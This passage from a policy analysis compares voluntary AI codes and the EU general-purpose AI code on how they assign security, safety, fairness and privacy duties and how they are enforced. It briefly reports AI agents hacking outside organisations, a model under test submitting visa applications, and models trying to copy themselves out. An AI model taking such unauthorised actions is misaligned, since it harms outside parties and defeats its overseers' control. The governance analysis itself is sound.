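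CIBC, a large bank, and Workday are among the code's 46 signatories. The fairness measures apply to a vendor such as Workday only if it developed the system. The agency theory in *Mobley* doesn't depend on who developed the system, so a vendor that bought its model could have no fairness measures to meet under the code and still face a discrimination claim.

Some signatories, including a lobbying group for technology companies and the body that regulates Quebec's estate agents, don't fit either column well. Readers of the list can't tell which measures such an organisation has taken on unless it explains what systems it develops or runs.

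Privacy appears only in the introduction, where ISED says that generative AI may affect privacy rights and that the code doesn't change companies' obligations under Canada's private-sector privacy act. A company could therefore carry out all 18 measures with a model trained on personal data it had no right to use.

Parliament had already legislated on privacy, which makes its omission from the Canadian code easy to defend but can't fully explain it, since Canada also had laws against discrimination and the code still covers fairness. Leaving privacy out may be better for accountability than the White House's promise of "advancing privacy". Signing the Canadian code doesn't suggest that a company protects data well, and people with a complaint know to go to the privacy commissioner.

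Nobody is responsible for checking whether signatories follow the code. Developers of public systems must arrange third-party audits before release, but the code doesn't specify what the auditors should examine or who should see the results. No measure requires a company to report to the government.

### From the G7 code to the Seoul commitments

In October 2023 the G7 agreed a code of conduct under its Hiroshima Process, with 11 actions for organisations that develop the most advanced AI systems. Many of the actions resemble the White House commitments, and the mixture of duties is similar. The first action, on managing risk, covers weapons, cyberattacks, self-replication, bias, breaches of privacy law and threats to democracy.

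Security has its own action, which covers physical security, cyber defences and insider threats. The eleventh action combines personal data, copyright and the use of better data to reduce bias, though each requires quite different work from a developer. Removing personal details from training data won't settle a copyright dispute with a novelist, and it can make bias harder to measure if those details include people's ethnicity.

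The G7 went further than the White House in checking on companies. At its request, the OECD designed a questionnaire, launched in February 2025, in which companies describe how they carry out the actions. About 20 organisations took part in the first round. The OECD publishes the answers, which readers can use to compare companies, but doesn't verify them. In Bovens's terms, the questionnaire provides the explanation but leaves judgment to others.

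Sixteen companies, including China's Zhipu, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The introduction to the commitments repeats the White House's eight subjects but cuts some of the detail. Red-teaming, which the White House wanted to cover bias, now covers "severe and novel threats". Public reports no longer have to discuss fairness. Companies still promise to prioritise research on societal risks, but that promise no longer mentions bias, discrimination or privacy.

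The rest of the document is mostly about catastrophic risk. Each company has to define thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable and explain how it will stay below them. If it can't stay below them, it must not develop or deploy the model. The companies choose the thresholds themselves, an objection Singhal raised to the resulting frameworks.

The Seoul text did include one requirement that anyone could check. Companies had to publish their frameworks in time for the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Outsiders needed no expertise or inside access to see that several companies had missed the deadline. This check needed no regulator and would have worked just as well in a code that covered all four duties, but it couldn't test whether a framework was any good.

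### A code about security alone

The British government published its *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* in January 2025. Like the others, it is voluntary, but it deals only with security. Its 13 principles cover the life of a system from design to the disposal of its data.

The code states under each principle who it mainly applies to. For example, keeping records of data, models and prompts is mainly a task for developers. Developers and system operators also appear in other codes, but the government added data custodians, who control permission to use data and are responsible for keeping it intact. Individual provisions are narrower, such as the one that makes developers responsible for supplying security updates and telling operators about them. The code also distinguishes what organisations "shall" do from what they "should" do and what they "can" do, so readers can tell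 which omissions are failures.

Naming duty holders doesn't remove the problem of many hands. Most of the principles apply to both developers and operators, so after a breach each could blame the other. The individual provisions make this harder but can't prevent it, because an operator may depend on information that only the developer has.

ETSI, the European standards body, turned the code into a technical specification in April 2025 and later into a full European standard, EN 304 223. The government doesn't inspect organisations that follow the code, but a customer can write the standard into a contract and pay a testing firm to assess a supplier against it.

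The British code is probably clearer partly because it covers one subject. But its drafters could also borrow from the detailed standards that security specialists had been writing for decades before anybody tried to write them for generative AI. Drafting a code on fairness alone would still have meant choosing between measures that conflict. Canada's table also shows that a document covering several subjects can name a duty holder for each measure.

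The British code also has a drawback that its clarity can hide. It covers attacks on AI systems but not attacks that people or agents carry out with them. In Khlaaf's terms, it covers security but not safety, so an AI company could follow every provision and still release a model that is very good at breaking into other companies' networks.

### The White House accord of 2026

Two months after the Hugging Face break-in became public, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a new agreement, the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The agreement is two pages long, including a page of signatures. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general.

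webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reproduces most of the wording. Each company has to set up four layers of "controls and audits":

- internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they are behaving as they should, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and that prevent them from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways
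- an internal team that makes sure the controls work and that someone fixes any problems
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these people

The accord is much better than the 2023 commitments at setting out who has to act and who checks. A company without an outside auditor or a board committee has plainly not kept it. The second and third layers both make one team responsible for several duties, since the same people may have to judge controls on hacking, germs and chemicals, but a company could employ specialists in each.

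The weakness is that the auditor has to assess whether the controls "are operating as intended", and the company decides what they are intended to do. If a company designed a monitor to catch one hacking attempt in ten, and it did, an honest auditor would have to report that it was operating as intended. Khlaaf's objection to developers' use of the word "safe" applies here too.

The list of dangers is short, and none of the four layers covers fairness or privacy. They also omit the protection of model weights, which the 2023 commitments covered in some detail. The accord lists cybersecurity among the dangers that models pose to others, while the British code uses the word to mean protecting AI systems from attackers. A company that cited compliance with one as proof of compliance with the other would therefore be wrong, and many of its customers might not notice.

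### Deadlines without penalties

The accord originally had no dates. On 3 December 2026 the companies agreed on dates with the administration's AI task force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. By 31 December each company must form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By 31 January 2027 it must have minimum internal standards for those controls and should "aim" to hold a meeting of the board committee.

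The auditors have no deadline for finishing. The companies will also hire them a month before the standards they are to audit are due, which is slightly odd. Hiring them early could be useful if they help make the standards stricter, but it would then be harder for them to criticise those standards later.

Reports differ on how firm the dates are. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, called them binding. But LaCasse relied on a Semafor report, which Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quoted as describing the accord itself as "nonbinding". Stan also reported that the pledges remain voluntary. LaCasse added that nobody knows what would happen to a company that missed a deadline, so "binding" seems too strong.

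The task force may develop into a proper forum. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reported that it adopted a charter in October. Its first action followed an incident in which an Anthropic model under test submitted visa applications, according to a State Department spokesman in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026). The accord is supposed to prevent exactly this kind of unintended access. The task force has shown it can summon companies and get dates from them, a job the 2023 commitments assigned to nobody, but not that it can judge their answers or penalise them.

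Trump has suggested other ways to deal with failures. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reported that he was considering a ten-person board to police the safety of AI tools. At the signing, he also named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could pursue misuse. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, pointed out that the list left out the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The FTC has since subpoenaed two of the signatories.

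### Paris and Dumfries House

Ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and Hugging Face, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026, at a meeting hosted by the French president, Emmanuel Macron. France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain also signed. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that the companies promised to provide ways to shut down their models and to let outsiders test them. Macron's three stated priorities were independent public evaluation of the most advanced models, better sharing of warnings after serious incidents, and more responsibility for developers; they did not include fairness or privacy.

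A shutdown mechanism suits a pledge because an outside tester could ask a company to demonstrate it. But the Call doesn't set shared limits on risk, so each company decides when to use the mechanism. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the declaration was too weak.

The Dumfries House Principles of December 2026 are much broader. They came out of a meeting that King Charles III hosted in Scotland, and the Ditchley Foundation, a charity that organises conferences, drafted them. LaCasse lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft among the signatories. The main aims of the ten principles are to protect the environment and make sure AI serves people. Developers are to build models that are "safe, honest and transparent by design", keep humans in control, and respect prudence, fairness and human dignity.

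This brings fairness back as a value, but with no way to measure it, no person or team within the company responsible for it, and no one to check it. "Safe, honest and transparent by design" also bundles three qualities in one phrase. A model that often admits its mistakes but occasionally helps someone make a poison would satisfy part of it. LaCasse reported that it was unclear whether the principles bind anyone.

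### Narrower codes are not always clearer

The six codes with detailed clauses treat the four duties as follows. "Shared" means the duty appears only in clauses that also cover another duty.

| Code | Security | Safety | Fairness | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House, 2023 | Own clause | Shared | Shared | Shared |
| Canada, 2023 | Own clause | Own clauses | Own clauses | None |
| G7, 2023 | Own clause | Shared | Shared | Shared |
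| Seoul, 2024 | An item in the introduction | Main subject | None | None |
| Britain, 2025 | Whole code | None | None | None |
| White House, 2026 | None for the model itself | Main subject | None | None |

All three codes from 2023 cover fairness, and none of the later ones does. Governments have partly unbundled the duties by dropping some of them. The 2026 accord is far easier to apply than the 2023 commitments when deciding who must act, but no easier when deciding what counts as success, and its test of success is weaker than the 2023 clause on model weights. Canada's code covers more subjects than the accord and is more exact about many of them. This suggests that bundling is not the main obstacle to holding companies to account.

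Six documents are too few to settle the matter, especially as they differ in purpose and politics. The accord still combines several dangers in its first layer. But the comparison suggests that tests remain vague even when there are fewer duties.

Leaving some duties out of a code also works only if someone else takes them up. The British code could reasonably leave discrimination to equality law and its regulators. American discrimination law still applies to the companies that signed the accord, but the federal agency that enforces it in employment now plans to withdraw its best-known numerical guidance.

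### Why governments choose broad wording

One good argument for broad codes is speed, and their supporters would rather have a vague pledge now than wait for a precise law. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and it came into force in August 2024, whereas the Dumfries House Principles took two months. When the 2026 accord appeared, Congress was at an impasse over AI, and Trump opposed legislation. Duball reported that House Speaker Mike Johnson said technological change had "rendered obsolete" a House task force's earlier proposals.

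Johnson's remark also supports the argument for flexibility. A code that listed the hacking techniques of 2023 would have been little use against the agents of 2026, whereas a general duty to test for cyber risks still applies. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, told the Associated Press that the accord was meant to balance regulation with room to innovate, including in safety and security (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) called the accord in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation, though one that left questions unanswered. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reported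 that the vice president also prefers working with AI companies to regulating them.

Broad wording may also attract more signatures. Google signed the Dumfries House Principles but not the Paris Call, which includes shutdown mechanisms and outside testing. Meta also did not sign the Paris Call, and in 2025 it refused to sign the EU's code of practice. This is weak evidence, since the American government didn't sign the Paris Call either, and companies may have followed its lead. Even soft wording can meet resistance. Shopify's chief executive, Tobi Lütke, publicly refused to support Canada's code in 2023, arguing that the country needed builders more than referees.

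Critics think this gives companies too much credit. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up part of the accord as "police yourselves". Robin Jia, a computer scientist also at Southern California, told the Associated Press that relying so heavily on self-policing was risky after the recent hacking incidents. Alex Pascal, who runs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, argued that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the harm. Rugaber and colleagues noted that the companies were already doing, or had previously promised, some of what they had just pledged.

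The critics' best evidence may be how long temporary codes last, since a code that is good enough for six months has to meet different demands if it is still the main one three years later. The White House commitments of 2023 were to apply until regulations covered substantially the same issues. Canada's government meant its code to fill the gap until Parliament passed an AI bill, but the bill died in January 2025.

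Speed and flexibility are also mostly reasons for using general wording rather than for combining the duties, since a general promise about security alone would have been just as quick to sign. Combining the duties has a separate political advantage, because campaigners against discrimination, privacy advocates and people worried about bioweapons can each find their concern in the text, and a government has to negotiate only once. Numbered clauses with a named duty holder, such as Canada's, keep most of that advantage without making the negotiation much longer.

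Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told reporters at the signing of the accord that it was "a start". Flexible wording is easiest to justify as a start, if somebody fills in the details later. The companies have agreed to meet regularly to work on standards, and the first are due on 31 January 2027. These standards are internal, however, and the deadlines don't cover publishing them.

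## How the European code treated fundamental rights

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is also voluntary, but it explains how to comply with a law. A company that refuses to sign the code, as Meta did, is still bound by that law. Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, assess and reduce any "systemic risk", report serious incidents and keep the models secure. These duties took effect on 2 August 2025 (Future of Life Institute, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025), and the European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. The Commission can examine a model, restrict its access to the market and fine the developer up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026).

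Under the Act, a systemic risk is specific to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, because of the model's reach or because of foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale through products that other companies build on the model. Fundamental rights include non-discrimination and the protection of personal data, so this one definition covers fairness and privacy as well as safety.

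The code's safety and security chapter was meant to turn this broad definition into steps developers could follow. According to interface's *The GPAI Code of Practice*, 13 experts led the drafting of the whole code, and more than 1,000 participants commented across four versions. The code also has chapters on transparency and copyright, and companies can sign each chapter separately.

Article 55 lets developers rely on the code to show that they comply. But *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) points out that only official European standards create a legal presumption of compliance. The AI Office could therefore find that a signatory had broken the Act even if the signatory had followed the whole code.

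### How discrimination left the main list

The first draft, in November 2024, included large-scale discrimination among the main systemic risks. The third draft, in March 2025, divided risks into a list that every signatory would have to assess and a list for "potential consideration". Discrimination and privacy were on the second list, along with child sexual abuse material and intimate images shared without consent. A signatory would assess a risk on that list further only if it was reasonably foreseeable and specific to the model's high-impact capabilities.

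The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital rights group, objected within days. Its *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) noted that the draft's best safeguards depended on which list a risk was on. Companies had to define severity levels for each risk on the main list and say which level was unacceptable. Outside assessors were required to examine only the risks the company had identified, so they had no duty to ask why it had left out discrimination.

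Legislators who had negotiated the Act, including Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's lead negotiator, also wrote to the Commission in March. They said they had never intended to make assessing these risks voluntary. They argued that capabilities help determine which models the rules cover, but that the developer of a covered model must assess all its systemic risks, including those to fundamental rights. In April a group that included the Ada Lovelace Institute and Article 19 cited the legislators' letter in one of its own, 5Rights Foundation's *Civil society's urgent warning*. The group feared that the drafters were under "huge pressure" to weaken the code so that more companies would sign.

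The drafters' best argument was the wording of the Act. In a statement accompanying the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chapter's chairs and vice-chairs called the link to frontier capabilities the core of the definition. They had assumed that the duties would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies. They also mentioned difficult trade-offs and legal constraints but did not explain which ones had affected fundamental rights.

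The Act's text gives some support to both sides. The legislators' account of their intentions is good evidence, but the definition they agreed to begins with "a risk that is specific to the high-impact capabilities". On the other hand, the Act's preamble mentions harmful bias and threats to privacy when it describes systemic risks. Developers must also report serious incidents that infringe fundamental rights, which would be odd if systemic risk excluded such harm.

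CDT also disputed the idea that discrimination has little to do with capability. It cited research showing that larger models can be more prejudiced against African American English even as they understand it better. This suggests that some discrimination grows with capability, but not that only the most advanced models discriminate. Whether such discrimination is "specific" to the capabilities of the most advanced models depends on how strictly one reads "specific".

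The drafters also had more practical reasons. According to the 5Rights letter, they wanted to make compliance easy by building on safety frameworks that many companies already used. The letter convincingly replies that only one of the frameworks they cited seriously tried to address human rights and child sexual abuse material, and Google's and Meta's left out bias. Companies had written these frameworks for their own purposes, so copying the frameworks' scope let companies help decide which risks the code would emphasise.

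Another reason was that harm to rights often appears only when someone builds a model into a product. This is partly true, as with the bank's lending tool described earlier. But the developer can test whether its model gives lower marks to essays written in a particular dialect. If it does, every product that uses the model to mark essays may have the same problem.

### What every signatory must assess

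The final chapter appeared on 10 July 2025 as *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues. It requires every signatory to assess four "specified" risks:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear:** helping someone carry out an attack or cause an accident with such materials
- **Loss of control:** people losing the ability to reliably direct, change or shut down a model
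- **Cyber offence:** making large, sophisticated cyberattacks possible
- **Harmful manipulation:** distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers

Signatories must also compile a list of other risks that could be systemic, drawing on examples that include discrimination, child sexual abuse material, non-consensual intimate images, and risks to privacy, freedom of expression and the environment. They then examine each risk and decide whether it meets the definition of systemic risk.

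| Step | The four specified risks | Discrimination and privacy |
|---|---|---|
| Consider the risk | Always | Always, as examples to draw on |
| Carry out a full assessment | Always | Only if the signatory finds the risk systemic |
| Set measurable risk levels | Always | If it is systemic and such levels are suitable; otherwise other criteria |
| Get an independent evaluation | Yes, with limited exceptions | Only if it is systemic, with the same exceptions |
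| Describe the process to the AI Office | Always | Always |

A signatory must consider discrimination to follow the chapter, so "optional" is too simple a description of the final text. But if it finds that its new model marks down essays in a dialect about as much as an older, weaker model did, it could conclude that the problem isn't specific to frontier capabilities and stop there. The AI Office would receive an account of its reasoning, but the affected students might not, because signatories have to publish only summaries of their reports, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

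The compulsory part still covers some rights issues. Harmful manipulation includes exploiting people on the basis of protected characteristics, and signatories must treat discriminatory bias as a possible source of systemic risk. They must also report serious incidents in which their model led to a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, within 15 days of learning that the model was involved. A company may therefore have to report a kind of discrimination that it was not required to assess in full.

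The European code sets a five-day deadline for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach, whether or not anyone was injured. On this point, it suits an incident like the Hugging Face break-in much better than California's SB 53 does.

### How the safety and security tests differ

The Safety and Security chapter by Samwald and colleagues puts the two in separate commitments with different tests. For safety, a signatory must take "appropriate" measures to keep systemic risks acceptable. The signatory sets its own criteria for "acceptable", adds a safety margin and explains its reasoning to the AI Office. It must not go ahead with a model whose risks fail those criteria. It may estimate risk in figures, such as a range of probabilities and the damage in euros, or in words such as "moderate" or "critical".

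Safety measures must also withstand attempts to get round them, such as jailbreaking, in which a user tricks a model into ignoring its safeguards. Testers looking for dangerous capabilities must be at least as skilled at drawing them out as the people likely to misuse the model, although the signatory writes the scenarios that determine who those people are.

For security, signatories must name the attackers they are defending against. These must include a group roughly equivalent to ten experienced, well-equipped professionals who have no existing access to the company and spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation. Signatories must also plan for insiders, including AI models that try to copy themselves out, and consider any other attackers they expect. The chapter doesn't expressly require them to defend against governments.

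An appendix lists measures such as a register of every stored copy of the model, encryption of at least 256 bits and a check of who has access at least every six months. A company may substitute another measure if it achieves the same objective. The commitment does not apply to models that are less capable than one anybody can already download, presumably because a thief would gain little by stealing them.

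An outsider with access to the company could check much more of the security commitment than of the safety commitment. A tester could attempt a break-in on the specified budget, although a failed attempt wouldn't prove that the next one would fail too. Neither test would reveal much about privacy, since the security commitment is meant to protect the model, not its users' personal data.

The safety commitment seems hard to judge mainly because it is vague. According to Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI*, the final version had less detail on risk frameworks than earlier drafts and relied more on general principles. Removing fundamental rights from the main list did not make the remaining safety duties more precise.

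### Who is responsible inside the company

Commitment 8 deals with the problem of many hands. A signatory has to assign four responsibilities for systemic risk, and the chapter presumes that it has done so properly if it follows a model arrangement:

- **Oversight:** a committee of the board, or another suitable independent body, oversees how the company manages risk.
- **Ownership:** executives who run research or products manage the risks their work creates and respond to serious incidents.
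- **Support and monitoring:** at least one executive who does not run those parts of the business, such as a chief risk officer, supports and checks the work and carries out risk assessments.
- **Assurance:** someone such as the head of internal audit tells the board whether the whole process is adequate, with outside help where appropriate.

*Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026), a European Commission study, focuses on these four responsibilities because they are the part of Commitment 8 that most needs clarifying. It interprets them according to the text's ordinary meaning, context and purpose, compares them with good practice in other safety-critical industries, and offers companies a checklist. Companies still needed this help more than a year after the code appeared, which suggests that assigning the roles is harder than it looks.

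Commitment 8 offsets some of the problems with a broad obligation by requiring signatories to name the people responsible. If a signatory had dismissed discrimination without much thought, the AI Office could ask the executive in charge of risk assessments to explain the decision. That executive should have less reason to defend a product than the person who runs the product. Without Commitment 8, the company could more easily claim that each department had thought another was dealing with discrimination.

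But the executive could reply that the risk wasn't specific to frontier capabilities, and Commitment 8 would not help the AI Office decide whether that was true. The four responsibilities are also divided by function, not subject. One executive may monitor bioweapons, hacking and manipulation, and nothing requires that person to know anything about discrimination. Evaluation teams need relevant expertise, but only in the risks the company has decided to evaluate. The company, not the executive, pays any fine the AI Office imposes.

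### Enforcement so far

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of models with systemic risk had to answer additional questions about Article 55. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the Commission asked how companies stop people or AI from stealing their models, how much access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor use after release. The Commission also asked more than 30 companies about copyright, including some that hadn't published the required summary of their training data, an omission that is easy to spot even when the same law imposes other duties.

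*EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reports that in October the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents hacked outside organisations. Both companies had supplied documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged these documents insufficient and sent formal requests (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes further questions about how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since.

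No fine had yet been reported by 6 December. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cited a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open in December or January. A Commission spokesperson said only that the Commission had requested information and was assessing the replies.

The companies may have a good defence, because the Act exempts research and both incidents happened during testing. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The code covers more of this work, because signatories recognise that they should manage risk throughout a model's development, including before release. If the exemption applies, the companies may have broken their commitments under the code without breaking the law.

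None of the questions reported so far concerns discrimination or privacy. This fits the code's priorities, but break-ins at several organisations would have made security urgent under almost any code. It is too early to infer how the AI Office would treat a model that discriminates.

The office also has limited capacity to look for such problems itself. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began, whereas the chapter's chairs had wanted 100 in its AI safety unit. Uuk describes an open letter in which The Future Society and others warned that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations. A company's decision to dismiss a risk is therefore especially important, because the office may have little other evidence.

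### Do other laws cover the difference?

The third draft justified the optional list partly on the grounds that other laws, and other parts of the AI Act, were better suited to the risks on it. For privacy, this is a fairly good argument. The GDPR already applies to developers that use personal data, and specialist authorities enforce it with larger maximum fines than the AI Act sets for developers of general-purpose models. CDT replied that regulators decide case by case whether a model itself contains personal data, which leaves companies unsure what they must do. The code could have made this clearer, but data protection authorities still regulate privacy under the GDPR.

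The argument is weaker for discrimination. Equality law mostly applies to the employer or lender, which may be unable to examine or repair the model behind its software. The AI Act has rules on bias for "high-risk" systems, such as hiring tools, but CDT pointed out that these apply to finished systems, not to general-purpose models. The company that makes a hiring tool may have to deal with a flaw it can't remove, with limited information from the model's developer. Other products built on the same model may not count as high-risk.

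CDT found little help in the EU's other digital laws. The Digital Services Act requires platforms and search engines to assess risks to fundamental rights only if they have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The Digital Markets Act, which governs the most powerful technology companies, contains no such duty.

Delays have since made the gap worse. The rules for hiring tools and similar systems were due to apply from August 2026, but legislators postponed them to December 2027, according to 高 (2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. From then, some organisations that use high-risk systems will also have to assess how those systems affect fundamental rights, but Uuk reports that the official form is still a draft. In March 2025 the drafters could not have known about the postponement, so their division of labour was more reasonable then than it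 is now.

Legislators have filled the gap in one area. Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has banned AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or that produce sexually explicit content without the consent of the person shown. The ban protects the public much more firmly than a duty to consider the risk would.

### A cost of narrowing, made easier by bundling

The final chapter harms accountability mostly by narrowing what companies must assess, rather than by hiding discrimination among other duties. It clearly lists four compulsory risks, and discrimination isn't one of them. A company can properly decide not to assess discrimination any further, and no other law yet requires the model's developer to do equivalent work.

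Bundling made this outcome easier. The Act defines systemic risk in a single clause, so risks from weapons and discrimination must both be specific to frontier capabilities. That condition suits weapons, because a weak model can't give much help to someone building one, but a mediocre model can do a great deal of harm through discrimination if thousands of employers use it. The definition also mentions reach, but reach alone isn't enough to meet it. A separate clause on discrimination could have used reach as its only condition.

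The drafters still had a choice under the shared definition, though. They had put discrimination on the main list in the first draft, under the same Act. They also kept harmful manipulation on the final list, although less advanced models can produce persuasive propaganda too.

The AI Office could still read the Act more broadly than the code's drafters did, because following the code is not conclusive proof of compliance. Since August, anyone has been able to use the Office's complaints tool to report a suspected breach of the rules it enforces. A complaint about a widely used model that penalises the use of a dialect would be a good test of which reading the Office accepts.

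## What happens when results are combined into one score

The European code sets separate tests for safety and security and never adds the results. Researchers and campaigners who assess AI companies often do add them, partly because a single figure is easy to compare and report, and which companies pass can depend on how the results are added.

### Averages, minimum scores and separate thresholds

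Suppose an assessor marks each of the four duties from 0 to 1 and passes any company with an average of at least 0.7. Company A scores 0.9 for security, safety and fairness but only 0.2 for privacy. Its average is 0.725, so it passes.

| | Company A | Company B | Company C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security | 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.2 |
| Safety | 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.2 |
| Fairness | 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.2 |
| Privacy | 0.2 | 0.65 | 0.2 |
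| **Average** (pass mark 0.7) | 0.725, passes | 0.725, passes | 0.2, fails |
| **Lowest score** (pass mark 0.6) | 0.2, fails | 0.65, passes | 0.2, fails |
| **Separate threshold** of 0.6 for each duty | Fails on privacy | Passes | Fails on all four |

Averaging gives A, which is very bad at privacy, the same score as B, which is decent at everything. Using the lowest score separates A from B but puts A level with C, although A is far better than C on three duties. A could also raise that score only by improving on privacy. Separate thresholds show which duty each company failed, so a privacy regulator would know to look at A.

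Changing the weights only shifts the problem from one area to another. If privacy counted for 29% of the total instead of 25%, A would narrowly fail. But security would then count for less, and a company with A's security and privacy scores swapped would get a slightly higher total than before.

A total also needs a common scale, which the four duties don't have. Somebody has to decide how many points to give for an ε of 1 and how many for an attack success rate of 2%. With separate thresholds, each duty can be measured in its own unit.

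A drawback of thresholds is that a good company can miss one by chance. If it has a 10% chance of failing each of four independent tests through bad luck, it will fail at least one 34% of the time (1 − 0.9⁴). Averaging reduces the effect of such errors. An assessor who uses thresholds should therefore retest companies that narrowly miss one.

### The cheapest way to pass

A combined score also affects what companies choose to work on. Suppose a company needs 10 points to pass, and each point costs 1 unit for security and 3 for fairness. The cheapest way to pass is to earn all 10 points from security, at a cost of 10, and ignore fairness. If the assessor requires at least 5 points in each area, the cheapest way to pass costs 5 × 1 + 5 × 3 = 20.

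The company ignores fairness completely only because each extra point in an area costs the same as the last. In practice, the first improvements are usually cheaper than later ones. If security points cost 1, 2, 3 and so on, while fairness points cost 3, 6, 9 and so on, the cheapest 10 points are eight for security and two for fairness. The company then does some work on fairness, but much less than the floor of five points would require.

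Employers have a similar problem when they pay bonuses. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, gave the example of paying teachers according to their pupils' test results. Critics of such schemes feared that teachers would concentrate on the basic skills in the tests and neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests don't measure.

In their model, an employer can't see how hard someone works, only imperfect measures of it, and pays a fixed wage plus a bonus proportional to each measure. The worker dislikes risk. In the main version, the cost of effort to the worker depends only on the total, so tasks compete for attention. If there are two tasks and each measure equals effort plus random error, the worker chooses efforts t₁ and t₂ to maximise

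α₁t₁ + α₂t₂ − C(t₁ + t₂)

where α₁ and α₂ are the bonus rates and C is the cost of effort. The fixed wage and the cost of bearing risk don't appear because the choice of effort doesn't change them. An hour costs the worker the same on either task, so all the effort goes into the task with the higher rate.

An employer who wants both tasks done therefore has to reward them equally. If nothing measures the second task, its bonus rate is effectively zero, and the best bonus rate for the first may also be zero, leaving only the fixed wage. This also assumes that people will do some work without a bonus. More generally, the harder it is to measure one task, the weaker the incentives should be for any task that competes with it.

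Publishing four scores instead of one may not solve the problem. If customers cared about the scores, a precise security score could still draw effort away from fairness when the fairness score was a poor measure. A minimum score for a duty has the same weakness, because it only works if the assessor can measure that duty.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also found that each task should be one person's responsibility, and that the easily measured tasks should go to one person and the rest to another. This supports separate teams, although it groups duties by how measurable they are rather than by subject.

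Unlike a single worker, an AI company can hire more people, so work on security need not take staff away from work on fairness. The two may still compete for computing power and senior managers' time. Some work also serves two duties, such as access controls that protect both model weights and users' data.

Signing a voluntary code doesn't usually earn a company a bonus, but it may affect its reputation. *The economics of career concerns, part II* (Dewatripont, Jewitt and Tirole, 1999) analyses government agencies whose officials are motivated by concern for their reputations. The companion paper, *The economics of career concerns, part I* (1999), assumes that people work partly to influence what the market thinks of their future productivity.

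They found that officials' incentives weaken when an agency pursues several missions and strengthen when it specialises. Incentives weaken further if the missions are "fuzzy", meaning that outsiders are unsure which ones the agency is pursuing.

The theory is useful here because it treats having many missions and having unclear ones as separate problems that make each other worse. A code that promises safety, security and trust without defining them has both problems. But AI companies also care about sales, and we can't use a theoretical model of officials' careers to estimate how large either effect would be for them.

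### Sixteen companies and the White House commitments

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the first comprehensive scoring of companies on the 2023 commitments. It turns the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own wording, and applies them to all 16 signatories.

The researchers used only what the companies had published by 31 December 2024, and ignored leaks, news reports and outside analysis. A company earned a point if its documents showed it had done what the indicator described. Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator, giving a source and a quotation for each score. They agreed on 363, or 75.6%, and the whole team discussed the rest.

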